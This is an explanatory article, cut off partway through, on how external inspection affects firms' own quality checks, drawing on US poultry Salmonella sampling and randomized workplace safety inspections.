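# Does external inspection change firms' internal quality control?

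## Inspection, internal checks and the accounts of how one affects the other

External inspection is any check of a firm's work by someone outside it, such as a government inspector, an accreditor or a private auditor. Internal quality control is the tests, reviews and procedures a firm uses to find and correct its own faults. Inspectors see only a small share of what most firms do, so much of an inspection's effect depends on how the firm behaves the rest of the time. A firm that expects an inspection may check its own work more, check it less because it expects the inspector to find the faults, or check it more only while the inspector is in the building.

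Chicken slaughter plants in the United States have both internal quality control and government sampling, in which officials test a small number of a firm's products or emissions and judge the whole by them. This arrangement dates from *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (1996), a rule of the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the part of the US Department of Agriculture that inspects meat and poultry. For internal quality control, the rule required each plant to write down its own sanitation procedures, plan controls for the steps where contamination can enter, and test carcasses regularly for *E. coli* to check those controls. The rule also set a standard for *Salmonella*, and FSIS undertook to do its own testing to see whether plants met it.

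Other industries rely on third-party audits, in which a private body that is neither the firm nor the regulator examines the firm, regardless of who pays for the audit. At frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models), an outside assessor called an embedded evaluator may also work inside the company with access to non-public systems, data or staff.

### Three outcomes

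Inspection can change three things at a chicken plant: the plant's own checks, meaning how many carcasses it tests and what it does after a bad result; compliance at the points inspected, such as whether the sampled carcasses pass; and product quality, meaning how much contaminated chicken leaves the building. One can change without the others. For example, a plant that learns which surfaces the inspector looks at can scrub those and neglect the rest, which improves its inspection record without reducing contamination in its chicken.

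Researchers mostly measure compliance and quality because inspectors write down violations and instruments record emissions, while few people outside a firm count the tests it runs internally. *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack, 2007) reviewed the research on pollution control for the US Environmental Protection Agency. The statistical studies it describes measure discharges, emissions, violation rates and time spent in violation. Surveys measure a firm's own conduct more directly, but they depend on what managers report about themselves.

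GAO, then the General Accounting Office, audits federal programmes for Congress. Its 1981 report *Improving Sanitation and Federal Inspection at Slaughter Plants* took an early look at plants' internal checks. GAO staff made surprise visits to 62 randomly selected slaughter plants in six states, and the supervisors who came along rated 16 of them unacceptable on at least one basic requirement. Some managers appeared to rely heavily on the federal inspectors to find sanitation problems and had few controls of their own. Inspectors also spent much of their time looking for grease, hair and bruises that the plants should already have removed. This is substitution, in which a firm does fewer checks of its own because it relies on the inspector to find faults. GAO had no uninspected plants for comparison, so it could not establish that inspection caused the neglect.

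### Deterrence, and when it turns into substitution

Deterrence is a change in behaviour caused by the expected penalty. It is specific when an inspected or fined firm changes its conduct, and general when other firms change theirs. In the usual economic account, which Shimshack traces to Gary Becker and George Stigler around 1970, a firm weighs the expected cost of breaking a rule against the gain.

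The same reasoning can be applied to a firm's own checks. Suppose that a firm works in batches and that a fault arises in a batch with probability *d*. The firm catches a share *q* of its faults, at a cost *c(q)* per batch that climbs faster the more it catches. If the firm misses a fault, an inspector finds it with probability *p* and fines the firm *F*. A fault that nobody finds reaches a customer and costs the firm *L* in returns, lawsuits and lost trade. The expected cost per batch is

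*c(q) + d(1 − q)[pF + (1 − p)L]*

and the firm minimises it by checking until the last bit of effort costs as much as it saves:

*c′(q) = d[pF + (1 − p)L]*

When inspection becomes more likely, each missed fault is a little more likely to cost the firm *F* and a little less likely to cost it *L*. If *F* exceeds *L*, the right-hand side grows and the firm checks more. If *F* is below *L*, the firm checks less, because a fault costs it less when the inspector finds it. *F* includes the fine and all other costs of discovery, such as a stopped production line or bad publicity.

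The numbers below are invented for illustration. Here *d* = 0.1, so 1,000 batches contain 100 faults, and *c(q)* = 50*q*².

| Case | *q* | Faults the firm catches | Faults the inspector finds | Faults that reach customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection, *L* = 200 | 0.20 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| *p* = 0.2, *F* = 500, *L* = 200 | 0.26 | 26 | 15 | 59 |
| *p* = 0.4, *F* = 500, *L* = 200 | 0.32 | 32 | 27 | 41 |
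| *p* = 0.2, *F* = 50, *L* = 200 | 0.17 | 17 | 17 | 66 |
| No inspection, *L* = 800 | 0.80 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| *p* = 0.2, *F* = 50, *L* = 800 | 0.65 | 65 | 7 | 28 |

With a fine of 500, inspection raises the number of faults the firm catches itself from 20 to 26. With a fine of 50, that number drops to 17, but customers receive fewer faulty goods than before because the inspector finds more than the three faults the firm no longer catches. A fall in internal checks therefore does not always mean worse products. It does in the last two rows, where the firm stands to lose 800 from each fault that gets out and already caught most faults without inspection. Inspection with a token fine weakens the firm's motive to check, and the number of faults that reach customers rises from 20 to 28.

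Substitution also depends on when the inspection happens. The model assumes that a fault the inspector finds never reaches a customer, which fits an inspector on a slaughter line. If the inspector tests goods that have already left the firm, the firm bears *L* whether or not the inspector finds the fault, and also pays the fine if the inspector finds it. The condition becomes *c′(q) = d(L + pF)*, so any fine increases internal checks.

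The slaughter plants GAO studied fit the low-fine case fairly well. Inspectors examined every carcass, so *p* was high for visible defects. The department could suspend inspection, which stops a plant, or withdraw it altogether, which it rarely did. It had no power to fine a plant for ordinary dirt, so GAO recommended financial penalties. Department officials doubted that they could administer penalties fairly or that penalties would work.

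Starbird (2000), in *Designing Food Safety Regulations*, published a fuller model of a food processor under sampling inspection. The processor chooses φ, the share of its units that meet the safety standard. The regulator draws *n* units from every lot of *N* and rejects the whole lot if more than a set number of them fail. Starbird separates an "internal penalty" *s*, which the processor bears on each unit in a rejected lot, from an "external penalty" *r*, which courts or customers impose for each unsafe unit that slips through. They play roughly the parts of *F* and *L*. Write *A* for the probability that a lot passes, *w* for the cost of prevention per unit and *k* for the cost of inspecting one unit. With the letters changed to avoid a clash, the processor's best choice satisfies

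*w′ = (A′/A)(w + kn/N + s) + A·r(N − n)/N*

The left side is the cost of making the product slightly safer. The first group of terms on the right is the saving from fewer rejected lots, and the second is the saving from fewer unsafe units on the market. The first group includes the prevention cost *w* because a processor that loses a lot must make another to meet demand, so rejection costs the processor money even when the regulator charges nothing.

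That is why the internal penalty sometimes makes no difference in Starbird's results. If the regulator tolerates no failures in the sample and the cost of prevention rises linearly, the processor aims for perfect safety even without a penalty. If the regulator wants perfect safety but tolerates a failure or two, no internal penalty will produce it, because the last improvements barely change the chance of passing. Only an external penalty large enough to outweigh the cost of those improvements can do that.

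Between those extremes, the strictness of the sampling plan matters a great deal. In Starbird's worked example, the regulator draws 10 units from each lot of 500 and wants 95% of units to be safe. With no external penalty, the smallest internal penalty that achieves this is $65.61 per unit if the plan allows no failures in the sample, $554.60 if it allows one and $3,488.53 if it allows two. An external penalty of $1,000 per unsafe unit lowers the no-failure figure to $9.87.

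Starbird also concluded that, for the plans he examined, penalties at inspection achieve a given level of safety more cheaply than lawsuits and lost sales do, so much so that a regulator might shield processors from outside liability. That comparison counts only the processor's costs, not those of the people who fall ill. The model has two further limits for studying internal checks. The regulator samples every lot, so the chance of inspection never varies. Also, φ measures quality, and the model does not distinguish between a processor that raises it by testing more and one that raises it by buying a better steam vacuum.

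Starbird (2005), in *Moral Hazard, Inspection Policy, and Food Safety*, modelled the 1996 rule again and judged the regulation of sampling procedures an effective tool for improving safety. Starbird and Amanor-Boadu (2006), in *Do Inspection and Traceability Provide Incentives for Food Safety?*, reached a result closer to substitution. They modelled a supplier that may have to bear part of the cost when unsafe food gets through, and found, to their surprise, that some minimum level of inspection error was then necessary to motivate clean deliveries. Plausibly, an inspector who misses nothing spares the supplier the cost of unsafe food reaching the market, which gives the supplier less reason to take care.

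### Observation and learning

The Hawthorne effect is a change in behaviour caused by being observed. People who know they are being watched may follow the written procedure out of pride, embarrassment or a wish to please, even when the observer has no power over them. The effect works on individual staff and does not depend on the firm weighing costs and benefits. It should begin when staff become aware of the observer and fade when the observer leaves, so an affected plant would run its scheduled tests carefully on the day of a visit and return to its old habits the day after.

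An inspection has a learning effect when it reveals a fault to the firm or draws its managers' attention to one. The firm may have wanted to comply but not known that a valve leaked, or that the night shift had stopped filling in the log. Anand, Gray and Siemsen (2012), in *Decay, Shock, and Renewal*, come nearest to this account. They used US Food and Drug Administration inspection data to follow drug factories around the world, and found that adherence to quality routines tends to decay and that an inspection halts the decay. In an account from the University of Minnesota's Carlson School, a business school, inspections renew attention to the routines, but the gains later fade. Fear of the regulator could produce the same pattern if it is strongest just after a visit. The inspection data also cover only the routines that inspectors examined.

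The accounts differ in what they lead one to expect:

| Account | When own checks change | How long the change lasts | Firms not inspected | Size of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence (*F* above *L*) | When the firm comes to expect inspection, often before any visit | As long as the expected penalty lasts | Check more if they think their own risk has risen | A larger penalty brings more checks |
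| Substitution (*F* below *L*) | When the firm starts to count on the inspector | As long as inspectors keep finding faults for it | No change unless they too expect an inspector | A larger penalty shrinks the fall and can reverse it |
| Hawthorne effect | When staff know that someone is watching | Until the observer leaves, or soon after | No change | No difference |
| Learning effect | After the visit or the report | Until routines decay or staff move on | No change unless the findings spread | No difference, except that a penalty may attract attention |

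Evidence on uninspected firms and on penalty size favours deterrence in at least one industry. Shimshack describes his work with Michael Ward on 217 pulp and paper mills. One additional fine cut the statewide rate of water pollution violations by about two-thirds in the following year, and nearly all of the reduction came from mills other than the one fined. The reduction shrank to about 27% in the second year. Larger fines had larger effects, while formal notices without a fine did little.

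Even there, the mechanism is less clear-cut than the model suggests. Shimshack also summarises a survey of 233 firms by Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan. Of the respondents, 89% could recall a penalty against another firm, though often not the amount, and 63% said they had taken some environmental action after hearing of one. The researchers concluded that penalties against other firms work more as a reminder, or as reassurance that cheats get caught, than as a source of fear. A reminder is close to a learning effect, though it reaches firms that no inspector has visited. Alm and Shimshack (2014), in *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, likewise judged that deterrence is important but does not fully explain what firms do.

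A short-lived response is weak evidence of the Hawthorne effect if the firm knows when the inspector is present, because a firm that cares only about money would also improve for one day and then relapse. Suppose the firm in the example, with *L* = 200 and a fine of 500, knows the date of the visit. On that day *p* is close to 1 and its best choice of *q* is 0.50. On every other day *p* is zero and its best choice is 0.20. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher has to vary the penalty while keeping the observation the same, or send observers who cannot report anyone and whom the staff know to be harmless. Improvement among firms that nobody visited also counts against a pure Hawthorne account.

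### Selection and detection

How often inspectors visit a firm can depend on how well it already performs. In 1981 the review branch of the federal meat programme visited plants in its worst category twice a year and those in its best category only every three years or on a sampling basis. Anyone who compared the two groups would find that dirtier plants were reviewed more often, and might wrongly conclude that review does harm. Selection can also make inspection look more effective than it is. If inspectors visit a plant because it has had an unusually bad year, the next year will probably be better with or without them.

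The cleanest way to measure the effect of inspection is to choose the inspected firms at random. Where nobody has done that, researchers often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in inspected firms with the change in uninspected firms. If monthly faults fall from 10 to 6 at inspected plants and from 5 to 4 at the others, the estimated effect is a reduction of 3 faults a month. This method removes any fixed gap between good and bad plants, but it assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without inspection. That assumption fails when plants are picked for inspection after a bad year.

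Random choice does not solve the separate problem of detection. The number of faults recorded depends on both how many exist and how many the inspector notices. In the invented example with a fine of 500, doubling *p* from 0.2 to 0.4 nearly doubles the recorded faults, from 15 to 27, even though the faults that reach customers fall from 59 to 41. Someone who read only the inspection reports would think the firm had become worse.

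Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, measured how far inspection records depend on the inspector. They analysed 426,831 unannounced inspections of Florida restaurants and found that an inspector new to a restaurant reported 12.7–17.5% more violations than a returning inspector did on a second visit. Restaurants could seldom know that a new inspector was coming, so their kitchens were probably not that much dirtier when one arrived. Jin and Lee attribute the gap partly to differences in strictness and taste between inspectors, and partly to new inspectors noticing what returning ones overlook. In their model, recorded violations equal actual violations multiplied by the chance of detection, and the data contain only the product. A restaurant may also clean to suit the habits of its last inspector, which improves compliance at the points inspected but may do little to make the food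 safer.

Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, used data from more than a thousand inspections to build statistical models that correct for violations that inspectors missed and those that carried over from one inspection to the next. Researchers can also measure the harm itself instead of relying on violation records. Gray and Shimshack (2011), in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, concluded from their review that enforcement reduces emissions as well as violations, which a change in record-keeping alone could not explain.

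That reassurance is only partial, because in several of the older studies in Shimshack's review the plants reported their own discharges. He illustrates the risk with research on hazardous waste, in which serious pollution violations fell and record-keeping violations rose as states spent more on environmental programmes. Firms may have polluted less, or they may have stopped reporting their own breaches. The figures could not show which, because the inspected firms had supplied some of them.

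## Salmonella sampling in United States chicken plants

Under the 1996 rule, FSIS originally tested chicken plants for *Salmonella* in sets of 51 carcasses. An inspector took at most one carcass a day at random from the line until a laboratory had results for 51. A plant passed if no more than 12 tested positive. Its own *E. coli* tests and hazard plan did not count towards the result.

Fifty-one birds are a very small part of a plant's output. *Producer Response to Public Disclosure of Food-Safety Information* (Ollinger and Bovay, 2020) uses FSIS records for 185 chicken plants from 2000 to 2010. The average plant slaughtered 48 million chickens a year, and FSIS never tested more than 158 from any one plant in a year.

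### What a set of 51 can detect

Suppose that a share *θ* of a plant's carcasses carry *Salmonella* and that each sample is independent of the others. With a limit of *c* positives, the chance of passing is

*P(pass) = Σ (51 choose k) θ^k (1 − θ)^(51 − k)*, summed from *k* = 0 to *c*

| True share positive | Chance of passing, limit 12 of 51 | Chance of passing, limit 5 of 51 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | over 0.99 | 0.96 |
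| 7.5% | over 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 10% | over 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 15% | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| 25% | 0.48 | under 0.01 |
| 30% | 0.20 | under 0.01 |

FSIS intended this leniency, setting the limit so that a plant performing at the industry's baseline would pass about 80% of the time. Under the limit of 12, a plant with a true rate of about 20% passes that often. When FSIS cut the limit to 5 in 2011, the baseline had dropped to 7.5%, and a plant at that rate again passed about 80% of the time. Real results probably vary more than the table implies, because birds from a heavily infected farm arrive together.

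A plant with a true Salmonella rate of 10% would almost never fail a sample set under the old limit, and a plant at 20% would fail about 20.7% of the time. FSIS reserved its more serious measures for plants that failed three sets in a row. A plant at 20% had about a 0.9% chance of that (0.207 cubed).

### Testing without publicity

*Public Disclosure of Tests for Salmonella* (Ollinger, Wilkus and colleagues, 2017) describes the first enforcement system, which used a series of lettered sample sets. A plant began with an "A" set. If it failed, FSIS examined the plant and opened a "B" set, then a "C" set. If the plant failed the "C" set, FSIS opened a "D" set and might temporarily suspend inspection. A plant cannot ship meat across state lines without inspection. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that FSIS could not withdraw inspection because of poor *Salmonella* results, so a plant could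 stay open even if it kept failing.

Ollinger and Bovay cite an estimate by Williams and Ebel that the 1996 rule cut illnesses from *Salmonella* in chicken by 190,000 a year between 1996 and 2000. The rule introduced sampling, hazard plans and sanitation procedures together, so how much of that reduction came from sampling is unknown. Between 2000 and 2005, however, the share of chicken samples testing positive rose from 9% to 14%, while the share fell by 59% in ground beef, by half in market hogs and by 72% in steers and heifers.

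The other meats faced *Salmonella* standards too, so sampling alone does not explain why chicken got worse. But the chicken standard gave plants little reason to improve. FSIS published results only for the industry as a whole, so buyers could not tell a plant with 2 positives from one with 12. The method for setting the limit also discouraged effort, because the limit could tighten only if the industry's *Salmonella* levels fell. In the deterrence model's terms, a plant lost little from a missed fault, whether or not FSIS found it.

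### Naming plants

FSIS first proposed publishing each plant's results in 2003. It withdrew that proposal, but in 2004 it said it would watch poor performers more closely. In February 2006 it replaced the letters with three categories. Category 1 was for plants with 6 or fewer positive samples out of 51, Category 2 for those with 7 to 12, and Category 3 for those that failed. FSIS warned that it would favour publication if fewer than 90% of plants reached Category 1. A single plant could do little to change that percentage, but it could keep its own name off the list. In March 2008 FSIS began posting the names of plants in Categories 2 and 3 on its website.

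Applying the later categories to the earlier years as well, the plants in Ollinger and Bovay's data performed as follows:

| Years | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2003 | 65% | 26% | 8% |
| 2004–2005 | 53% | 36% | 11% |
| 2006–2007 | 77% | 19% | 4% |
| 2008–2010 | 89% | 10% | 2% |

To separate the three announcements, Ollinger and Bovay fitted a model whose main terms are

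*S = μ + γt + ρ₁(2004 onwards) + ρ₂(2006 onwards) + ρ₃(2008 onwards)*

Here *S* is a plant's share of positive samples in a year, *μ* is a constant for each plant, *γt* is a time trend and each *ρ* is the change in level that begins with an announcement. The model also adjusts for recalls, news coverage, prices and the plant's category in the previous year. The 2004 announcement affected only plants that had performed at Category 3 level the year before. Their share of positive samples fell by about 5 percentage points relative to other plants. The share was 6 to 10 points lower from 2006, and a further 3 to 5 points lower from 2008.

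Those estimates add up to between 9 and 15 points, although the average plant's share fell by only 5 to 7 points, from about 12% in 2001–2006 to between 5% and 7% in 2007–2010. The estimates are larger because they include both the fall and a further rise of roughly 1 point a year that, according to the model, would have happened without the announcements. If the rise would have stopped anyway, the effects are smaller. There was also no comparison group, because FSIS inspects all but the smallest plants. Ollinger and Bovay looked at hogs and ground beef, which faced the extra oversight but not the threat of publication, and found no effect of the announcements there. They treat this as only suggestive, since *Salmonella* in those industries was already following a different trend.

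The timing still favours publicity over the other explanations. The fall came after the 2006 warning, and much of it came before FSIS had named any plants. This fits deterrence, because a plant that expects publication has reason to invest in advance. A Hawthorne effect would not explain the timing, because inspectors had already been taking carcasses from the same lines for years.

But FSIS changed several things at once in 2006. It promised plants their individual results as soon as they were available, which could have helped managers learn of faults. It also arranged to get genetic fingerprints of the *Salmonella* it found and share them with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. That made investigators more likely to trace an outbreak to a particular plant, so plants had more to lose if contamination reached customers. Ollinger and colleagues (2017) could not rule out pressure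 from buyers or better tracing, and concluded that all of these forces contributed to a fall in positives from 14% to 2% over 2006–2014.

Publishing plants' names in 2008 seems to have worked through buyers, since a plant that sells to demanding customers has more to lose from appearing on the list. Ollinger and Bovay divided the plants by their record before 2004. Plants with a good or middling record improved by a further 4 to 6 points once FSIS began to publish names, while plants with a poor record did not change. Oddly, after 2003 the good plants had got worse by 6 points and the poor ones had improved by 5. Some of that must be chance, because plants that were merely lucky in 2000–2003 were counted as good and their luck did not last. Chance is a less likely explanation for the fall from 2006 because it appeared in all three groups.

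The 2017 report puts the odds that a plant with a poor year would improve the next year at about 49 to 1. Ollinger and colleagues attribute this to closer scrutiny, but some improvement after a bad year would occur anyway.

Bovay (2020), in *Moral hazard under discrete information disclosure*, used results for individual carcasses from 1999 to 2018 and dated the main effect differently, estimating that the start of publication in 2008 cut the rate of positives by about 55%. Carcass results allow more precise dating than yearly averages, but an estimate of a sudden change can also include the effects of other events around the same date. Publicity reduced positives in both analyses, but the estimates differ on how much of the reduction came from the threat.

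### A limit the worst plants could not meet

In July 2011 FSIS cut the limit from 12 positive samples to 5 and from then on named only the plants that failed. The table of pass probabilities suggests that the change shifted the incentive to improve from the dirtiest plants to those fairly close to the new limit. Under the old limit, a plant that lowered its true Salmonella rate from 30% to 25% raised its chance of passing from 0.20 to 0.48. Under the new one, the same improvement barely helped, because the plant would almost certainly fail either way. Going from 10% to 5% earned a plant no reward under the old limit but raised its chance of passing from 0.60 to 0.96 under the new one.

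Ollinger, Lim and Evans (2024), in *Salmonella Control in Chickens*, studied 164 plants over 2009–2014. They ranked the plants by their average results for 2007–2011 and split them into fifths. Only the second-worst fifth improved after the new limit took effect, by 3.6 percentage points, an estimate significant only at the 10% level. The three best fifths already performed well enough for Category 1 under the new limit and had little reason to change.

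It is puzzling that the worst fifth of plants showed no clear improvement. They averaged 11% positive, which gave them about an even chance of passing a set, so most could realistically have passed. Ollinger, Lim and Evans suggest that FSIS had no formal way to penalise a plant for missing the standard, so failing may have cost less than preventing contamination. Some plants may also have had customers who preferred chicken processed without antibacterial rinses. It is also possible that these plants did change and the study missed it. The estimate for the worst fifth is a rise of 1.8 points with a standard error of 5.5, which is consistent with anything from a fall of 9 points to a rise of nearly 13.

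The same paper also reports that the gap between the best and worst fifths shrank from 13.3 points in 2008–2009 to 2.8 points in 2012–2014, which it partly attributes to the stricter limit. But the ranking was based on the 2008–2009 results, so chance alone would have narrowed the gap somewhat.

Bovay found a sharper split. He estimated that plants that had performed poorly before July 2011 tended to do even worse afterwards, while middling plants improved and the best did not change. The estimated net effect was to raise the rate of positives by about 140%. Unless the rise was brief, it is hard to reconcile with the yearly figures, which kept falling to about 2% in 2014. Both papers find improvement among middling plants and none among the worst, as one would expect if the new limit mattered only to plants that could realistically meet it and the penalty for failing was weak.

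### Sets, windows and predictability

A fixed set also lets a plant track its results during testing. Once it has 7 positives, it has lost Category 1 under the old limits. If the limit is 5 and it has no positives after 46 tests, it cannot fail. In either case, the remaining tests cannot change whether it meets the limit, so a plant that cares only about its category can relax its controls.

To detect this, Bovay measured each plant's leeway before every test:

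*leeway = (limit − positives so far) / tests remaining*

A leeway below 0 means the plant has already missed the limit, and a leeway of 1 or more means it is certain to meet the limit. Bovay compared results just on either side of 0 and just on either side of 1. In 2006–2008, when only the plant and FSIS knew the plant's category, the next carcass was 6.1 percentage points more likely to test positive once the plant had lost Category 1, and 7.9 points more likely once it had fallen into Category 3. In 2008–2011, when both outcomes put the plant's name on the website, he found no significant change. In 2011–2015, the next carcass was 8.9 points more likely to test positive after a plant lost Category 1, which no longer led to publication, but results did not worsen after a plant fell into Category 3, which still did.

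If the jump only reflected bad spells that continued after plants exceeded the limit, it should also have appeared in 2008–2011, but it did not. However, Bovay's estimates of 7.9 and 8.9 points do not hold up when he changes the statistical method, although the 6.1-point estimate does. He also infers plants' effort from the *Salmonella* results, without data on what they did differently.

Another weakness of sets was that FSIS sampled a plant for a couple of months and then might not return for a long time, especially if the plant had done well. Staff could see when a set was under way, so a plant could control *Salmonella* more carefully during those weeks and save money afterwards. Audit firms have a similar opportunity when they know which years a regulator will review them.

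In May 2015 FSIS replaced sample sets with continuous sampling and judged each plant on a moving 52-week window. A bad result now counted for a year, and a failing plant stayed on the public list for at least three months. Ollinger, Lim and Evans report that Ollinger, Lim and Knott (2024) found a further drop in *Salmonella* at poorly performing plants after sampling became more evenly spread. That fits a deterrence account in which a plant improves when it can no longer tell which weeks it will be judged on.

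Plants still had some opportunity to relax under the new system. For 2015–2018, Bovay found that the next carcass was 2.2 percentage points more likely to be positive once a plant was sure to stay off the list in the window ending soonest. The estimate ranges from 2.0 to 3.9 points across his methods, and in one of them it is only marginally significant. The finding is surprising because the next result still counted towards many later windows. Managers seem to have focused on the nearest deadline even though later ones also mattered.

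FSIS changed the scheme again in November 2018. It stopped counting follow-up samples (the extra tests it takes after poor results) towards a plant's category, according to its training text *Pathogen Reduction* (2021).

### Cleaner carcasses and the chicken people eat

Bovay reports that the share of carcasses testing positive for *Salmonella* fell from 16.2% in 2005 to 2.4% in 2015. But Ollinger, Lim and Evans put *Salmonella* infections from chicken at about 310,000 a year and describe the number as steady over the past several years.

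Part of the reason may be that carcass tests do not cover the chicken that plants sell in pieces. FSIS introduced separate standards for parts and ground chicken in 2016, and plants worked under them for about two and a half years before the agency published their categories. Consumer Federation of America's *Taking Salmonella Seriously* (2018) then reported that most large poultry companies had at least one parts plant over the limit of 15.4% positive samples. Almost all of Koch Foods' plants failed. The Federation campaigns for stricter rules, but the categories came from FSIS. They closely resemble the carcass results before 2006, when there was also a standard but no publicity.

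The studies of disclosure used only carcass results, so they measure compliance at the point of inspection and cannot show how much safer the chicken in kitchens became.

### What the plants checked themselves

FSIS's data contain much less information about internal checks than about *Salmonella*. The closest measure is the inspectors' record of whether plants carried out their own sanitation and hazard-control tasks properly. Over 2000–2010, inspectors judged that the average plant fell short on 10.3% of its pre-shift sanitation tasks, 9.2% of its sanitation tasks during the shift and 3.6% of the tasks in its hazard plan. In the somewhat different group of plants that Ollinger, Lim and Evans studied over 2009–2014, the figures were 13.2%, 7.9% and 2.5%. The recorded quality of these routines barely changed between the two periods, although *Salmonella* fell sharply.

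The routines also had little relation to a plant's *Salmonella* results. According to the 2017 report, chicken plants control *Salmonella* mainly with automation, chemicals and heat, and ordinary cleaning guards against many other kinds of contamination too. Plants may therefore have responded to publicity with stronger washes or better equipment, without changing their routine checks much. They may also have done more of their own *Salmonella* testing, which the inspectors' task records would not show. Those records also depend on the inspector's judgement, which limits what can be inferred from small changes in them.

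Buyers asked for more than the rule required even before FSIS threatened to publish. In a 2001 survey, about 60% of responding chicken plants had agreements with buyers, and Ollinger and Bovay report that about two-thirds of plants had contracts stricter than the FSIS standard. Some large buyers ran their own testing programmes, including the restaurant chain Jack in the Box, which started one after an outbreak nearly bankrupted it in the early 1990s. Plants with buyer contracts had lower *Salmonella* levels, but the survey ran only once, so it cannot show whether publication later led plants to check more.

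### The cost of finding contamination

The poultry industry has complained that a plant that tests its chicken and finds contamination fares worse than one that does not test. FSIS does not use a plant's own results to set its category, but a positive result can leave the plant with meat it has to hold back, cook or throw away, and with a record that an inspector may later read.

The model from the previous section shows how much this can matter. Let *G* be the extra cost that falls on a firm when its own test finds a fault. The firm now checks until

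*c′(q) = d[pF + (1 − p)L − G]*

In the invented example with a fine of 500, a customer loss of 200 and a one-in-five chance that the inspector finds a missed fault, the firm caught 26 of its 100 faults, and 59 reached customers. If each fault it finds costs it 100, it catches only 16, fewer than the 20 it caught with no inspector, and 67 reach customers.

A regulator can require firms to test, so that they cannot save money by staying ignorant, or it can reduce the penalty for an honest bad result. The 1996 rule did both for *E. coli*. Every slaughter plant had to test, and FSIS used the results as a guide to whether the plant had its process under control, but a bad result was not in itself a violation. For *Salmonella*, the rule let plants decide how much of their own testing to do.

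### The 2024 proposal and what followed

In August 2024 FSIS proposed a rule that would have regulated plants' internal checks more closely. Poultry plants would have had to sample carcasses at more than one point on the line and analyse the results by statistical process control, in which a firm works out how much its results normally vary and investigates any that fall outside that range. For example, a plant that runs 50 tests a week and usually gets 5 positives has a standard deviation of about 2.1 positives. With the common threshold of three standard deviations, it would investigate any week with 12 or more positives. The plant can then respond to a change in its process without waiting for FSIS to fail it.

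The proposal also contained a much harsher penalty than being listed on a website. Raw chicken would have counted as adulterated, and so unfit for sale, if it carried at least 10 units of *Salmonella* per gram or millilitre and any detectable amount of the strains FSIS considered most dangerous. This penalty would also have raised *G*, because a plant whose own test showed such a result could not lawfully have sold the lot, while a plant that had not run the test might have shipped it without knowing.

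FSIS withdrew the proposal in April 2025, after many commenters questioned its legal basis, its science and its cost. Plants remained subject to the 2011 limit for carcasses, the three categories and the moving 52-week window. Plants and their buyers still largely decided how much to test for *Salmonella* beyond the samples FSIS takes.

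## Random safety inspections of workplaces

FSIS samples nearly every chicken plant, which left the *Salmonella* studies without a comparison group. Workplace safety inspectors reach far fewer firms. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces federal safety rules directly in 29 states, and state agencies do so in the other 21. A 2017 draft of Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* reports that together they made 75,000 inspections in 2016, covering less than 1% of the 8 million workplaces under those rules. For some inspections, the agencies chose workplaces at random.

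### Inspections by lot in California

In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) studied California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, which randomly selected workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection between 1996 and 2006. About half of all safety inspections follow a complaint or an accident, so inspected workplaces tend to be dangerous or to have just had a bad year. Random selection removes that bias, so any difference that emerges afterwards between the selected workplaces and the rest is probably due to the inspections.

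The study compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 uninspected ones. For each inspected firm, Levine and colleagues looked for an uninspected firm in the same industry and region of California, and if they found several, they chose the one closest in number of employees. All the firms had a single site and at least 10 employees. Levine and colleagues estimated the effects of inspection using difference-in-differences on yearly records.

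The study counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, not from the injury logs that OSHA requires firms to keep. Levine (2012) told Congress that inspectors often find these logs incomplete and order firms to keep them properly, which can raise the recorded count. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled after OSHA fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping.

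| Outcome | Estimated effect of inspection | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries | −9.4% | −16% to −2% |
| Injury costs | −26% | −40% to −8% |
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

The published intervals for the first two rows are −0.177 to −0.021 and −0.513 to −0.083. They appear to be on a logarithmic scale, since their midpoints convert to falls of 9.4% and 26%. The table gives the intervals as percentages. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. There was evidence that the fall in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period the study covered.

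Department of Labor reviewers rated the causal evidence in Levine and colleagues' study only "moderate". The researchers knew which firms Cal/OSHA had selected at random for inspection, but they did not have the full list it had selected from. Because inspectors had some discretion, some of the comparison firms may have been selected but not inspected. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which is reassuring. Still, the reviewers classed the study as non-experimental, although Levine had described it to Congress as a randomised controlled trial.

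It is unclear whether the deterrence model can explain the savings. Compensation costs averaged $25,253 a year per firm, so a 26% cut saved the firm and its insurer about $6,600 a year. A firm that had already weighed the costs and benefits of safety would have few such savings left to make, unless the insurer kept most of the money or the improvements cost as much as they saved. The study cannot rule out the second possibility, because payroll averaged roughly $2.3 million a year and a compliance cost of a few thousand dollars, well under 1% of that, would be too small to detect. If the improvements were cheap, managers had probably overlooked them, which fits a learning effect.

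### The federal cut-off and the federal lottery

From 1999 to 2014, OSHA ran a programme called Site-Specific Targeting in the states it covers directly, and a few state agencies took part. OSHA collected injury figures from workplaces with at least 40 employees in hazardous industries. Each year it put the about 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates on a primary inspection list and the about 7,000 with the next-highest rates on a secondary list.

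Li and Singleton (2019), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared workplaces just above the primary cut-off with those just below it. The two groups were much alike, but OSHA was more likely to inspect the first. Their estimate is a ratio:

*effect of an inspection = jump in the injury rate at the cut-off / jump in the chance of inspection at the cut-off*

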